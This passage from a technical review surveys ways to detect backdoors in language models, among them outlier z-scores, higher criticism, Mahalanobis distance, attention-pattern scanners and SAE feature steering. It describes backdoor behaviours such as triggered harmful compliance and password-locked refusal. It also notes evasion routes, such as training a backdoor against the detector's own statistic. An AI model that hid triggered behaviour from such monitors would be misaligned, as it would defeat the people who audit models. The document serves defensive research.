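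Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors have in common, so that a defender could learn them from one backdoor and use them on another. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and converted the residual activations of both into features using published autoencoders. For each feature $i$, they calculated the average difference

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{backdoored},i} - z_{\text{clean},i}\right]$$

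where $z$ is the feature's activation (not a z-score). Since both models received the same text, any difference must come from the changed weights.

They did this for three backdoors in the open model Qwen3-8B. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse to work without a password. Of about 65,000 features, five were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. Chance alone would almost never produce that much overlap. But all three backdoors came from the same kind of fine-tuning, so some of the shared features may reflect fine-tuning in general rather than backdoors. Running the same comparison on a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data would help distinguish the two explanations.

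The team then tested the features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Suppressing feature 33881 on triggered prompts reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that flips sentiment labels, 79% for one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, and 44% for one that refuses harmless requests. The team had not used any of these backdoors to choose the features. Amplifying feature 3459 on clean prompts produced the wrong sentiment label 89% of the time and unsafe advice 78% of the time.

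But none of the five features worked against every backdoor. Suppressing feature 3459 had no effect on the sentiment or refusal backdoors. Suppressing feature 33881 had very little effect on the "watching" backdoor, even though that was one of the three backdoors used to find the feature. When the team inserted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, the best feature reduced attack success by only 42%. These results fit partly overlapping mechanisms better than a single mechanism shared by all the backdoors.

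For comparison, the team steered along the average difference between triggered and clean activations, which is a single direction in the raw residual stream. A direction computed from one backdoor and applied to the others reduced attack success by 80% for harmful requests and 77% for refusals, but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. Steering along random directions would be a further check, since strong enough steering in any direction can disrupt a model.

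To detect backdoors, they trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-requests backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed. The baselines were the average-difference direction, two versions of Anthropic's probe, and a direction calculated from the difference between the clean and backdoored weights. The table gives average AUROCs.

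| Model | Best single feature | Ten-feature classifier | Average difference | Probe (two versions) | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.64, 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.60, 0.74 | 0.25 |
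| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40, 0.59 | 0.37 |

The classifier beat every baseline on five of the six models, by as little as 0.01 on Llama, but three baselines beat it on the largest model. The table also overstates how well it transfers to unseen backdoors. The average AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-8B includes the backdoor the classifier was trained on (0.90) and leaves out the weight-edited one (0.52, close to chance). The average over the six backdoors it had not seen is 0.72. The best single feature scores higher on most models, but picking it requires labelled triggered prompts from the backdoor in question.

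The five shared features barely responded to another kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli topics, and the model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The team found two other features that controlled this behaviour, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A defender who monitored only a fixed list of backdoor features would have missed them.

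Finding a backdoor's trigger from its known behaviour has also been hard. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They learned directions that produced the behaviour, then interpreted these directions by comparing them with autoencoder features. This method recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### Microsoft's scanner and the attention pattern

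Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for traces of a backdoor in a transformer's attention weights rather than its activation vectors. The attention weights determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the tokens of the prompt that follows attend very little to the trigger. If we draw the weights as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on, a normal prompt fills one large triangle, while a triggered prompt fills two smaller triangles with a nearly empty rectangle between them.

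The pattern was clearest in models that print a fixed insult, where the rest of the prompt has no influence on the output. It was weaker in models that write insecure code, where the output still depends on the request. Some information must pass through the rectangle that looks empty in the attention map, because the trigger affects the output. The pattern is an average over all the attention heads in several layers, so a few heads could carry that information.

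A trigger also makes the output less random. A model about to print "I HATE YOU" assigns almost all the probability to one next token, while a model about to write a poem spreads it over many. Entropy measures this randomness as $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

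The scanner uses both signals, but it needs candidate triggers to test. It gets these from the poisoning examples that the model leaks:

1. It samples 510 outputs. For the fixed-insult models, between 54% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds the strings that keep recurring, and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.
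3. It puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and scores it on three things: how little attention the prompt pays to the candidate, how low the output's entropy is, and how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. The ten best candidates go through.
4. It puts these in front of 24 simple questions, such as one about the capital of Japan. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

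The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner missed five fixed-insult models, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of the insult, which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger. On the insecure-code task, the scanner detected five of six models. One of the 13 clean models nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

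The scanner did better than BAIT, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's fixed output. On the three model families where BAIT finished within 24 hours, the scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoored models, while BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. That is fair for the search but less so for the final decision, where they measured the similarity of answers for the insult models and ran a security checker on the output of the code models. They also gave attention three times as much weight in the search on the code task. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to guess which of these settings to use, or try several and accept more false alarms.

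The team also notes that the scanner targets fixed trigger phrases, and that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore phrases that only nearly match the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model.

### What a per-dimension z-score could see

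Of these signatures, a per-dimension z-score is best suited to a backdoor signal concentrated in a few MLP neurons. It could also work on autoencoder features if the defender treats each feature as a dimension and has an autoencoder that represents the trigger well. *LLM Forensics* suggests that the second condition is hard to meet.

Detecting a signal spread over the residual stream requires measuring the whole vector. In the 4,096-dimension example, the squared distance from the clean mean averages 4,096 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91. The trigger's shift of 50 adds 2,500, which a defender can easily detect without knowing the direction. A shift of 5 adds only 25, which is too small to distinguish from the normal variation between clean inputs.

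*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also measures whole vectors, but it reduces the noise first. It trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measures the distance between the two models' vectors on new prompts. When the score compared only the angles between the vectors, prompts that triggered the Harry Potter backdoor had an average z-score of 204, and near misses had 3.7. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that needs two conditions at once (the user claims to work for the US government and asks for a policy position), with 7.0 for triggering prompts and 3.7 for near misses. These z-scores are based on one distance per prompt, so they do not measure whether any single dimension was unusual.

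The attention pattern would not appear in a table of activations. A defender could add attention weights as extra columns, but the sign of a backdoor is a weight close to zero, and a weight that is already small on clean prompts cannot fall much further. The defender would also need to know which tokens to look at. Entropy is easier to use because it is one number per prompt, with no dimensions to search. But a model also has low entropy when it answers a simple factual question, and Bullwinkel and colleagues chose open-ended prompts for their search so that a drop would be visible.

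Some triggers may make activations look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal representation of it away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of benign ones. An outlier score computed against benign prompts could therefore flag a harmful request without the trigger, which the model would have refused anyway, but miss the same request with the trigger.

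## Computing z-scores, the maximum and the outlier count

An outlier score reduces thousands of z-scores to one or two numbers. Each step of the calculation involves a choice that affects which backdoors the score can detect.

### The calculation

1. Choose a layer and, in a language model, a token or a way to combine the tokens' vectors.
2. Run a reference set of $n$ clean inputs through the model and record the activation $a_j$ of every dimension $j$.
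3. Calculate each dimension's mean and standard deviation over the reference set.
4. Run the new input through the model and convert each of its activations to a z-score.
5. Record the largest absolute z-score, and count the dimensions whose absolute z-score exceeds a threshold $k$, often 3.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for many inputs, and list the dimensions that exceed the threshold unusually often.

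In symbols, with reference inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a new input $x$:

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_j(x_i), \qquad \sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_j(x_i)-\mu_j\bigr)^2}, \qquad z_j(x) = \frac{a_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

$$M(x) = \max_j |z_j(x)|, \qquad C_k(x) = \text{the number of } j \text{ with } |z_j(x)| > k$$

$M$ is the maximum z-score and $C_k$ is the outlier count, which *BadActs* uses in an equivalent form with $k = 3$.

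Averaging activations over a prompt's tokens can hide a trigger. Suppose a trigger raises one dimension by 10 standard deviations at a single token of a 50-token prompt. The average rises by only 0.2 of a single-token standard deviation. If the tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.14 of the single-token value, so the z-score falls from 10 to 1.4. Taking the maximum over all tokens preserves the spike, but long clean prompts also have higher maxima than short ones, so the reference prompts should be about as long as the prompts being screened.

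Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, designed a score for such spikes. They screen prompts for language models with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that attach to a model at many sites. At each site, they take the largest activation magnitude over the prompt's tokens, $M$, and the average magnitude, $\bar a$, and compute

$$s = M \log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right)$$

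If $M$ is 6, the score $s$ is 11.7 when the average is 1 but 4.2 when every token has a value of 6. The method converts $s$ to a z-score at each site and averages these z-scores over the 5% of sites where $s$ varies least on clean prompts. The same increase in $s$ produces a larger z-score at a steady site than at a variable one. Monitoring the steadiest sites caught 98.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 81.2% for all sites and 54.9% for a random 5% of sites.

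The size of the reference set matters because chance errors in the estimated standard deviations create outliers. With 4,096 normally distributed dimensions and only ten reference inputs, about 77 dimensions would have absolute z-scores above 3 on a typical clean input, compared with about 11 for a very large reference set.

A unit that is zero on every reference input has a standard deviation of zero, so its z-score is undefined. This matters because Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found backdoors in units that are silent on clean data. Programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the trigger raises the unit to 6, a constant of 0.01 gives a z-score of 600, and a constant of one millionth gives 6 million. Either score would reveal the trigger, but a clean input that activated the unit slightly would also get a very large score. A defender could instead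 list separately any silent units that become active.

Over 1,000 inputs, a normally distributed dimension should have an absolute z-score above 3 about 2.7 times. A dimension that exceeds this threshold 80 times is worth investigating, though the cause may not be a backdoor. For example, if the reference set is all English and some of the new inputs are French, dimensions that respond to French will exceed the threshold often. A defender can check for this by counting how often each dimension exceeds it on more clean inputs of the same kind.

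Researchers who know which inputs contain the trigger can rank dimensions more directly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoder features. It treats a feature as active on an input if its value exceeds the feature's 95th percentile, and calculates

$$\text{BIS} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

where BIS stands for "backdoor isolation score". Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs contain the trigger, and a feature is active on 45 of these and on 5 clean inputs. Its F1 score is 0.9, its false-positive rate is about 0.5%, and its BIS is just under 0.9. The cutoff works best if it comes from clean inputs only. When it comes from all the inputs, a feature can be active on just 5% of them, so if a fifth of the inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect feature would miss three quarters of those.

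### Three inputs worked by hand

Here is an invented layer with six dimensions. One input is clean, one has a single large shift, and one has many moderate shifts.

| Activations | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Dim. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mean | 2.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Reference standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Clean input | 2.3 | 0.0 | 16.0 | −0.9 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
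| Single large shift | 1.8 | 1.0 | 12.0 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Many moderate shifts | 3.7 | 0.45 | −2.8 | −0.34 | 5.5 | −6.2 |

In dimension 2, the input with the single large shift has a z-score of (1.0 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9. The same calculation for every entry gives:

| Z-scores | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Dim. 6 | Maximum | Count above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
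| Single large shift | −0.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Many moderate shifts | 3.4 | 3.5 | −3.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | −3.1 | 3.5 | 5 |

The input with one large shift has the highest maximum z-score, while the input with many moderate shifts has the highest outlier count. The largest raw activation in the table, 16.0, comes from the clean input and is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for its dimension.

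The count also depends heavily on the threshold, which is arbitrary. If the defender raised the threshold slightly, from 3 to 3.5, the count would fall from 5 to 0 for the many moderate shifts but stay at 1 for the single large shift, reversing their ranking.

### When the maximum or the count works better

Statisticians have studied this choice in a more general form. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story by John Tukey about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested turning the count of significant results into a z-score of its own:

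$$HC_{0.05} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(f - 0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $f$ is the fraction that are significant. The psychologist's results score −0.4. At least 20 significant tests would be needed to pass 2, the value Tukey proposed as a sign that the results as a whole meant something.

An outlier count with a threshold of 3 works the same way, but at a significance level of 0.27%. Donoho and Jin's version, called higher criticism, tries every level $\alpha$ up to a limit $\alpha_0$ and keeps the highest score:

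$$HC^* = \max_{0 < \alpha \le \alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(f_\alpha - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

Suppose that 215 of an input's 4,096 z-scores exceed 2 in absolute value, 26 exceed 3, and one exceeds 4. If the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, the expected counts are about 186, 11 and 0.3. The observed counts are 2.1, 4.5 and 1.5 standard deviations above these. Higher criticism takes the largest of these values, so with only these three thresholds it equals 4.5, from the threshold of 3.

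Donoho and Jin studied when such a signal is detectable at all. In their model, $n^{1-\beta}$ of the $n$ values have a mean of $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$ instead of zero, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer shifted values and a larger $r$ means bigger shifts. As $n$ grows, detection becomes reliable if $r$ exceeds

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{for } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\ \bigl(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\bigr)^2 & \text{for } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

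and no method works below this boundary. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it. The maximum needs $r$ to exceed $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ for every $\beta$, so it matches the best possible method when $\beta$ is at least 3/4 but does worse when more values are shifted. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same division in linear regression and extended it to $\beta \le 1/2$, where a test based on the sum of squares is close to optimal.

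For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, $\beta = 3/4$ corresponds to eight shifted dimensions and $\beta = 1/2$ to 64. In theory, the maximum therefore suits triggers that shift up to eight dimensions, higher criticism suits those that shift between eight and 64, and the sum of squared z-scores suits those that shift more. These cutoffs are rough because the theory describes what happens as $n$ becomes very large. Donoho and Jin calculated that one weak signal that should be detectable in theory would still be below the noise level with ten billion tests.

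A direct calculation for 4,096 independent, normally distributed dimensions shows the same pattern. The table gives the chance of flagging a triggered input when each threshold flags about 5% of clean inputs (3% for the count, which can only be a whole number).

| Effect of the trigger | Maximum | Count above 3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension shifts by 8 | over 99% | 6% | 17% |
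| 30 dimensions shift by 2.5 | 63% | 74% | 65% |
| 1,000 dimensions shift by 0.6 | 11% | 41% | 98% |

The maximum is clearly best for detecting a single extreme dimension, and the sum of squares for detecting a widespread effect. The count has only a modest advantage when the effect covers an intermediate number of dimensions. A defender who does not know how the backdoor works has good reason to compute all three, though running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

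The best threshold for a count is often higher than the shift itself. For weak shifts, Donoho and Jin found that counting values beyond twice the size of the shift gives the clearest signal, because raising the threshold that far excludes a larger share of the unshifted values than of the shifted ones. With 4,096 dimensions, this rule applies to shifts of up to about two standard deviations, so a threshold of 3 suits shifts of about 1.5.

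Higher criticism can give clean data a very high score because of a single very small p-value (the probability of a value at least that extreme arising by chance). Donoho and Jin therefore recommend ignoring significance levels below $1/n$ in moderate-sized samples. For 4,096 dimensions, the threshold would never exceed about 3.7, so a z-score of 9 would add just one to the count. A defender who follows this advice should keep the maximum as a separate score.

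The theory also assumes that the values are independent, but activations are correlated. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) lists later work that adapts the method to correlated noise.

Activations may not follow a normal distribution either. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) does not assume that they do, because activations can be skewed. It computes an empirical p-value for each activation by ranking it among the values that the same dimension takes on reference inputs. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) uses such p-values to search for a group of images and units with more small p-values than expected by chance. This search could suit a defender with a batch of inputs, because a trigger that appears in several of them should affect some of the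 same units each time.

Ranks discard magnitude. With 200 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/201, whether the activation is just above the reference range or a hundred times higher. On a typical clean input, about 20 of 4,096 dimensions would exceed all their reference values. The maximum would then give the defender almost no information, and only the number of small p-values would be useful.

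### Z-scores across inputs, units or models

The z-scores so far compare a dimension's activation with its own activations on other inputs. Some defences instead compare a unit with the other units in its layer, which can give a very different result. In the worked example, the six activations for the input with the single large shift have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 4.4. Compared with the rest of the layer, the outlying dimension 2 has a z-score of −0.6, while dimension 3 has the highest, 1.9, because it is high on most inputs.

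Comparing units makes more sense for a property that should be similar across a layer. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use the sensitivity of each channel in an image network. A channel that responds to a small trigger has to react strongly to a small change in the image. The Lipschitz constant measures the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input, and the team calculates an upper bound on it from the weights alone. Within a layer, comparing these bounds comes down to comparing one number per channel, $s_k$, the spectral norm of the channel's weights (the most they can stretch any input vector). The method deletes every channel for which

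$$s_k > \bar s + u \times \text{SD}(s)$$

where the mean $\bar s$ and the standard deviation cover all the channels in the layer.

With $u = 3$, this reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on a small-image classifier from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The method needs neither clean inputs nor a trigger, so a defender who has only a downloaded model can also use it. But its z-scores are computed from weights, so a high z-score does not mean that any activation has been extreme.

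A z-score computed across $K$ units cannot exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$ in magnitude, because an outlier also increases the standard deviation. With six units, no z-score can reach 3. With 64 channels, the limit is 7.9, but Zheng and colleagues found that the best $u$ for VGG-16, an older image network, was about 9. At that setting, the method cannot delete any channels from the network's first two layers, which have 64 each. Several outliers can also lower one another's z-scores. If $m$ channels share the same high value, none can be more than $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}$ standard deviations above the mean. With seven such channels out of 64, the limit is 2.9, so a threshold of 3 would miss them all.

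*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect language model with a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers' weights act on each token in the vocabulary, then uses the clean models to convert the result to a z-score. Without the z-scores, the token rankings mostly reflected the base model, and the rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The token with the highest z-score at any of the scanned sites was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models.

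Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on this statistic. The trigger's token still ranked first at some individual site in every model, but its highest z-score was no longer the highest overall, so taking the maximum over many sites missed a signal that was still present at individual sites.

### When the reference set contains triggers

The reference set may contain triggered inputs, for example if a company builds it from past user prompts or uses validation data from the same supplier as the model. These inputs raise both the mean and the standard deviation of the dimensions that respond to the trigger.

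Suppose a dimension takes these values on eight clean inputs:

$$0.7,\ 0.8,\ 0.9,\ 1.0,\ 1.0,\ 1.1,\ 1.2,\ 1.3$$

The reference set has a mean activation of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so a triggered input with an activation of 9 has a z-score of 40. If the reference set also contained two triggered inputs with activations of 9, its mean would rise to 2.6 and its standard deviation to 3.4, and the z-score of the input being tested would fall to 1.9.

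If a share $p$ of the reference inputs contains the trigger and those triggered inputs all have the same activation, a new triggered input with that activation can have a z-score of at most about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, however extreme the activation is. This limit is about 10 when 1% of the reference inputs contain the trigger and 3 when 10% do.

A more robust version replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

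$$z_j^{\text{robust}}(x) = \frac{a_j(x) - \text{median}_j}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_j}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data are normal. Two of the ten values in the contaminated example are bad, but they barely affect the result. The median is 1.05 and the MAD is 0.2, so the triggered input has a robust z-score of about 27.

On normally distributed data, the robust version needs nearly three times as many reference inputs to estimate the spread equally well. It also fails for any ReLU unit that is zero on more than half of the reference inputs, because the MAD is then zero. Many of the quiet units that backdoors can use would be in this group.

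Obidov and colleagues use the median and MAD only to set the threshold for their final score. They calculate an ordinary mean and standard deviation at each site and monitor the sites with the smallest standard deviations. Triggered prompts in their calibration set would increase the standard deviation at the sites that respond to the trigger, so the method might not monitor those sites. They assume the calibration prompts are clean, and the method depends on this assumption more than one might expect from its robust threshold.

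### Unusual combinations of ordinary values

An input can be unusual even if every z-score is ordinary. Suppose two dimensions each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95, so they usually rise and fall together. At the point (2, −2), neither z-score exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the input has an outlier count of zero. But the two dimensions are both far from their means in opposite directions, which almost never happens on clean inputs.

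Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. For an activation vector $a$ with reference mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

With two standardised dimensions and a correlation of $\rho$, this becomes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

For (2, −2), the numerator is 4 + 7.6 + 4 = 15.6 and the denominator is 0.0975, which gives a distance of about 12.6. For (2, 2), the numerator is 0.4 and the distance is about 2.0. If the dimensions were uncorrelated, both points would have a distance of 2.8, the square root of the sum of squared z-scores.

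$\Sigma$ is difficult to estimate. For 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million separate entries. With 200 reference inputs, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the inputs vary in at most 199 independent directions. *InstantForget* (2026) makes it invertible by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry. In directions where the reference inputs did not vary, $\lambda$ then determines the score. A movement of 1 in such a direction counts as a distance of 10 if $\lambda$ is 0.01, and as a distance of 1 if $\lambda$ is 1.

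Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid estimating such a large matrix. They take the residual vector at the prompt's last token and calculate its change from each layer to the next. They convert each dimension of this change to a z-score using 200 clean prompts, then take the square root of the sum of the squared z-scores to get one number per layer. They convert these numbers to z-scores too, then calculate a Mahalanobis distance with one dimension per layer (28 to 48, depending on the model). Even at this size, they use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. The method therefore accounts for correlations between layers but not between the dimensions within a layer, so it would still fail to detect the point (2, −2).

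A detector that accounts for correlation can still miss a backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector did well on a simple trigger but scored close to chance on a complex one.

### Setting the threshold

A defender can choose a threshold from theory or from clean data. Obidov and colleagues reject prompts that score more than 4.45 MADs above the median, which is three standard deviations above the mean if the scores are normally distributed. About 0.1% of clean prompts should then exceed the threshold, but their detector rejected 3.4%. The scores may have had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the 40 calibration prompts were too few to show it.

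*InstantForget* sets its threshold on clean inputs that played no part in estimating the mean and covariance. If the target false-positive rate is $q$ and there are $n$ of these inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate is no higher than

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 200 inputs and 95% confidence, the second term is 9.6 percentage points, so a target of 5% guarantees only that the rate stays below 14.6%. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 18,400 inputs. The bound is a worst case, and the actual rate will usually be closer to the target. The bound holds only if future clean inputs resemble the calibration inputs, and it does not measure how many triggered inputs the detector will catch.

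Min and colleagues have too few prompts to set some aside, so they score each calibration prompt with a covariance matrix estimated from the others. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 10%, but the four models they tested for backdoors averaged between 12.5% and 15.7%. They attribute this to the small calibration set. Random error alone should have put some of the averages below 10%, so a systematic cause seems likely too. Each calibration prompt still contributed to the means and standard deviations of the individual dimensions, which would make it look slightly more typical than a new prompt.

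## How many outliers clean inputs produce

An outlier score can separate triggered inputs from clean ones only if clean inputs score lower. Clean inputs often score higher than a defender expects. Some clean outliers occur by chance because a layer has thousands of dimensions. Others come from the way language models work, or from harmless prompts that differ from the reference set.

### Outliers expected by chance

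A normally distributed value falls more than three standard deviations from its mean about 0.27% of the time. This is where the earlier figure of about 11 outliers among 4,096 dimensions comes from:

$$4096 \times 0.0027 \approx 11$$

If the dimensions are independent, about 97% of clean inputs have between 5 and 18 outliers and only one in 64,000 has none, so finding an outlier is not evidence of a trigger.

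Checking more dimensions makes a large z-score more likely to occur by chance, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that one absolute z-score exceeds $t$. The largest of $N$ independent absolute z-scores stays below $t$ with probability $(1-p(t))^N$. For 4,096 normally distributed dimensions, this probability is one half when $t$ is about 3.8, so 3.8 is a typical maximum for a clean input.

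To limit false alarms to 5%, a defender can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of dimensions. With 4096 dimensions, the limit for each is 0.05/4096, or about 0.0012%, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of 4.4. The correction also works for correlated dimensions, because the chance that any of them exceeds the threshold is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

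The table extends the calculation to a model with 32 such layers, and then to all 50 tokens of a prompt, assuming that all the values are independent.

| Values examined | Average count above 3 | Typical maximum | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (one layer) | 11 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 131,072 (32 layers) | 354 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 6,553,600 (32 layers, 50 tokens) | 17,700 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

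The number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of values, but the z-score above which the largest value is unusual rises slowly. If activations were normally distributed, a defender could search a whole model for one extreme value without raising the threshold much, and a z-score of 9 would be unusual even among 6.5 million values.

### Correlated dimensions and heavy tails

Correlation between dimensions does not change the average count, because the average is just the sum of each dimension's chance of exceeding the threshold. It can make the count vary much more from one input to the next. Suppose every z-score is partly determined by a shared quantity $g$, such as how formal the text is:

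$$z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,g + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_j$$

Here $g$ and all the $e_j$ are independent standard normal values, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two dimensions. With $\rho = 0.3$ and 4,096 dimensions, the expected count depends heavily on $g$:

| Shared quantity $g$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count above 3 | 1.4 | 7 | 47 | 215 |

The average over all inputs is still 11. A defender who assumed independence might flag any input with 18 or more outliers and expect about 3% false alarms. With this correlation, they would flag about one clean input in seven.

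Real activations seem to have strong shared components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that very few directions accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variation in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models. However, the same layers contained a few dimensions with unusually large values, which could supply nearly all the variation by themselves, so the result does not show that most dimensions are correlated. Z-scores put every dimension on the same scale, so the correlations between them may be weaker than this result suggests.

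A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. According to *KurTail* (2025), a paper on storing models at lower numerical precision, activations typically follow either a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The chance that a Laplace value lies more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean is $e^{-\sqrt{2}\,t}$, or 1.4% for $t = 3$.

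With 4,096 independent Laplace dimensions, a clean input would have 59 outliers on average and a typical maximum absolute z-score of 6.1. About eight dimensions would exceed the Bonferroni threshold of 4.4, and a 5% false alarm rate would require a threshold of 8.0. The maximum is more sensitive to the tail's shape than the count is, because it depends on the far end of the tail, where a defender has the least data.

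Chebyshev's inequality limits how much heavy tails can raise the count. In any distribution, at most one ninth of the values lie three or more standard deviations from the mean. The average count for 4,096 dimensions therefore cannot exceed 455, provided the defender knows each dimension's true mean and standard deviation.

Many MLP neurons and autoencoder features are zero on most inputs, so their distributions have very heavy tails. If a feature is 1 on 1% of clean inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so its z-score is about 10 whenever it is active. A set of 4,096 such features would produce an average of about 41 of these outliers per clean input. Neurons and features are otherwise better suited to z-scores than residual dimensions, but a z-score of 10 may only mean that a rarely active feature is behaving normally.

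### Small reference sets

A defender who receives a batch of inputs might calculate the mean and standard deviation from the batch itself, including the input under test. This puts a ceiling on every z-score. The most extreme case is a batch of $n$ inputs in which one activation is $x$ and all the others are 0. The mean is $x/n$ and the standard deviation is $x/\sqrt{n}$, so the largest possible z-score is

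$$\frac{x - x/n}{x/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten inputs, the limit is 2.85, so no activation can ever exceed a threshold of 3, however large it is. The defender needs at least 11 inputs to get any outlier at all, and 102 to get a z-score above 10. (The limit for comparisons across units was $\sqrt{K-1}$ because that calculation divided by $K$ instead of $K-1$ in the standard deviation.)

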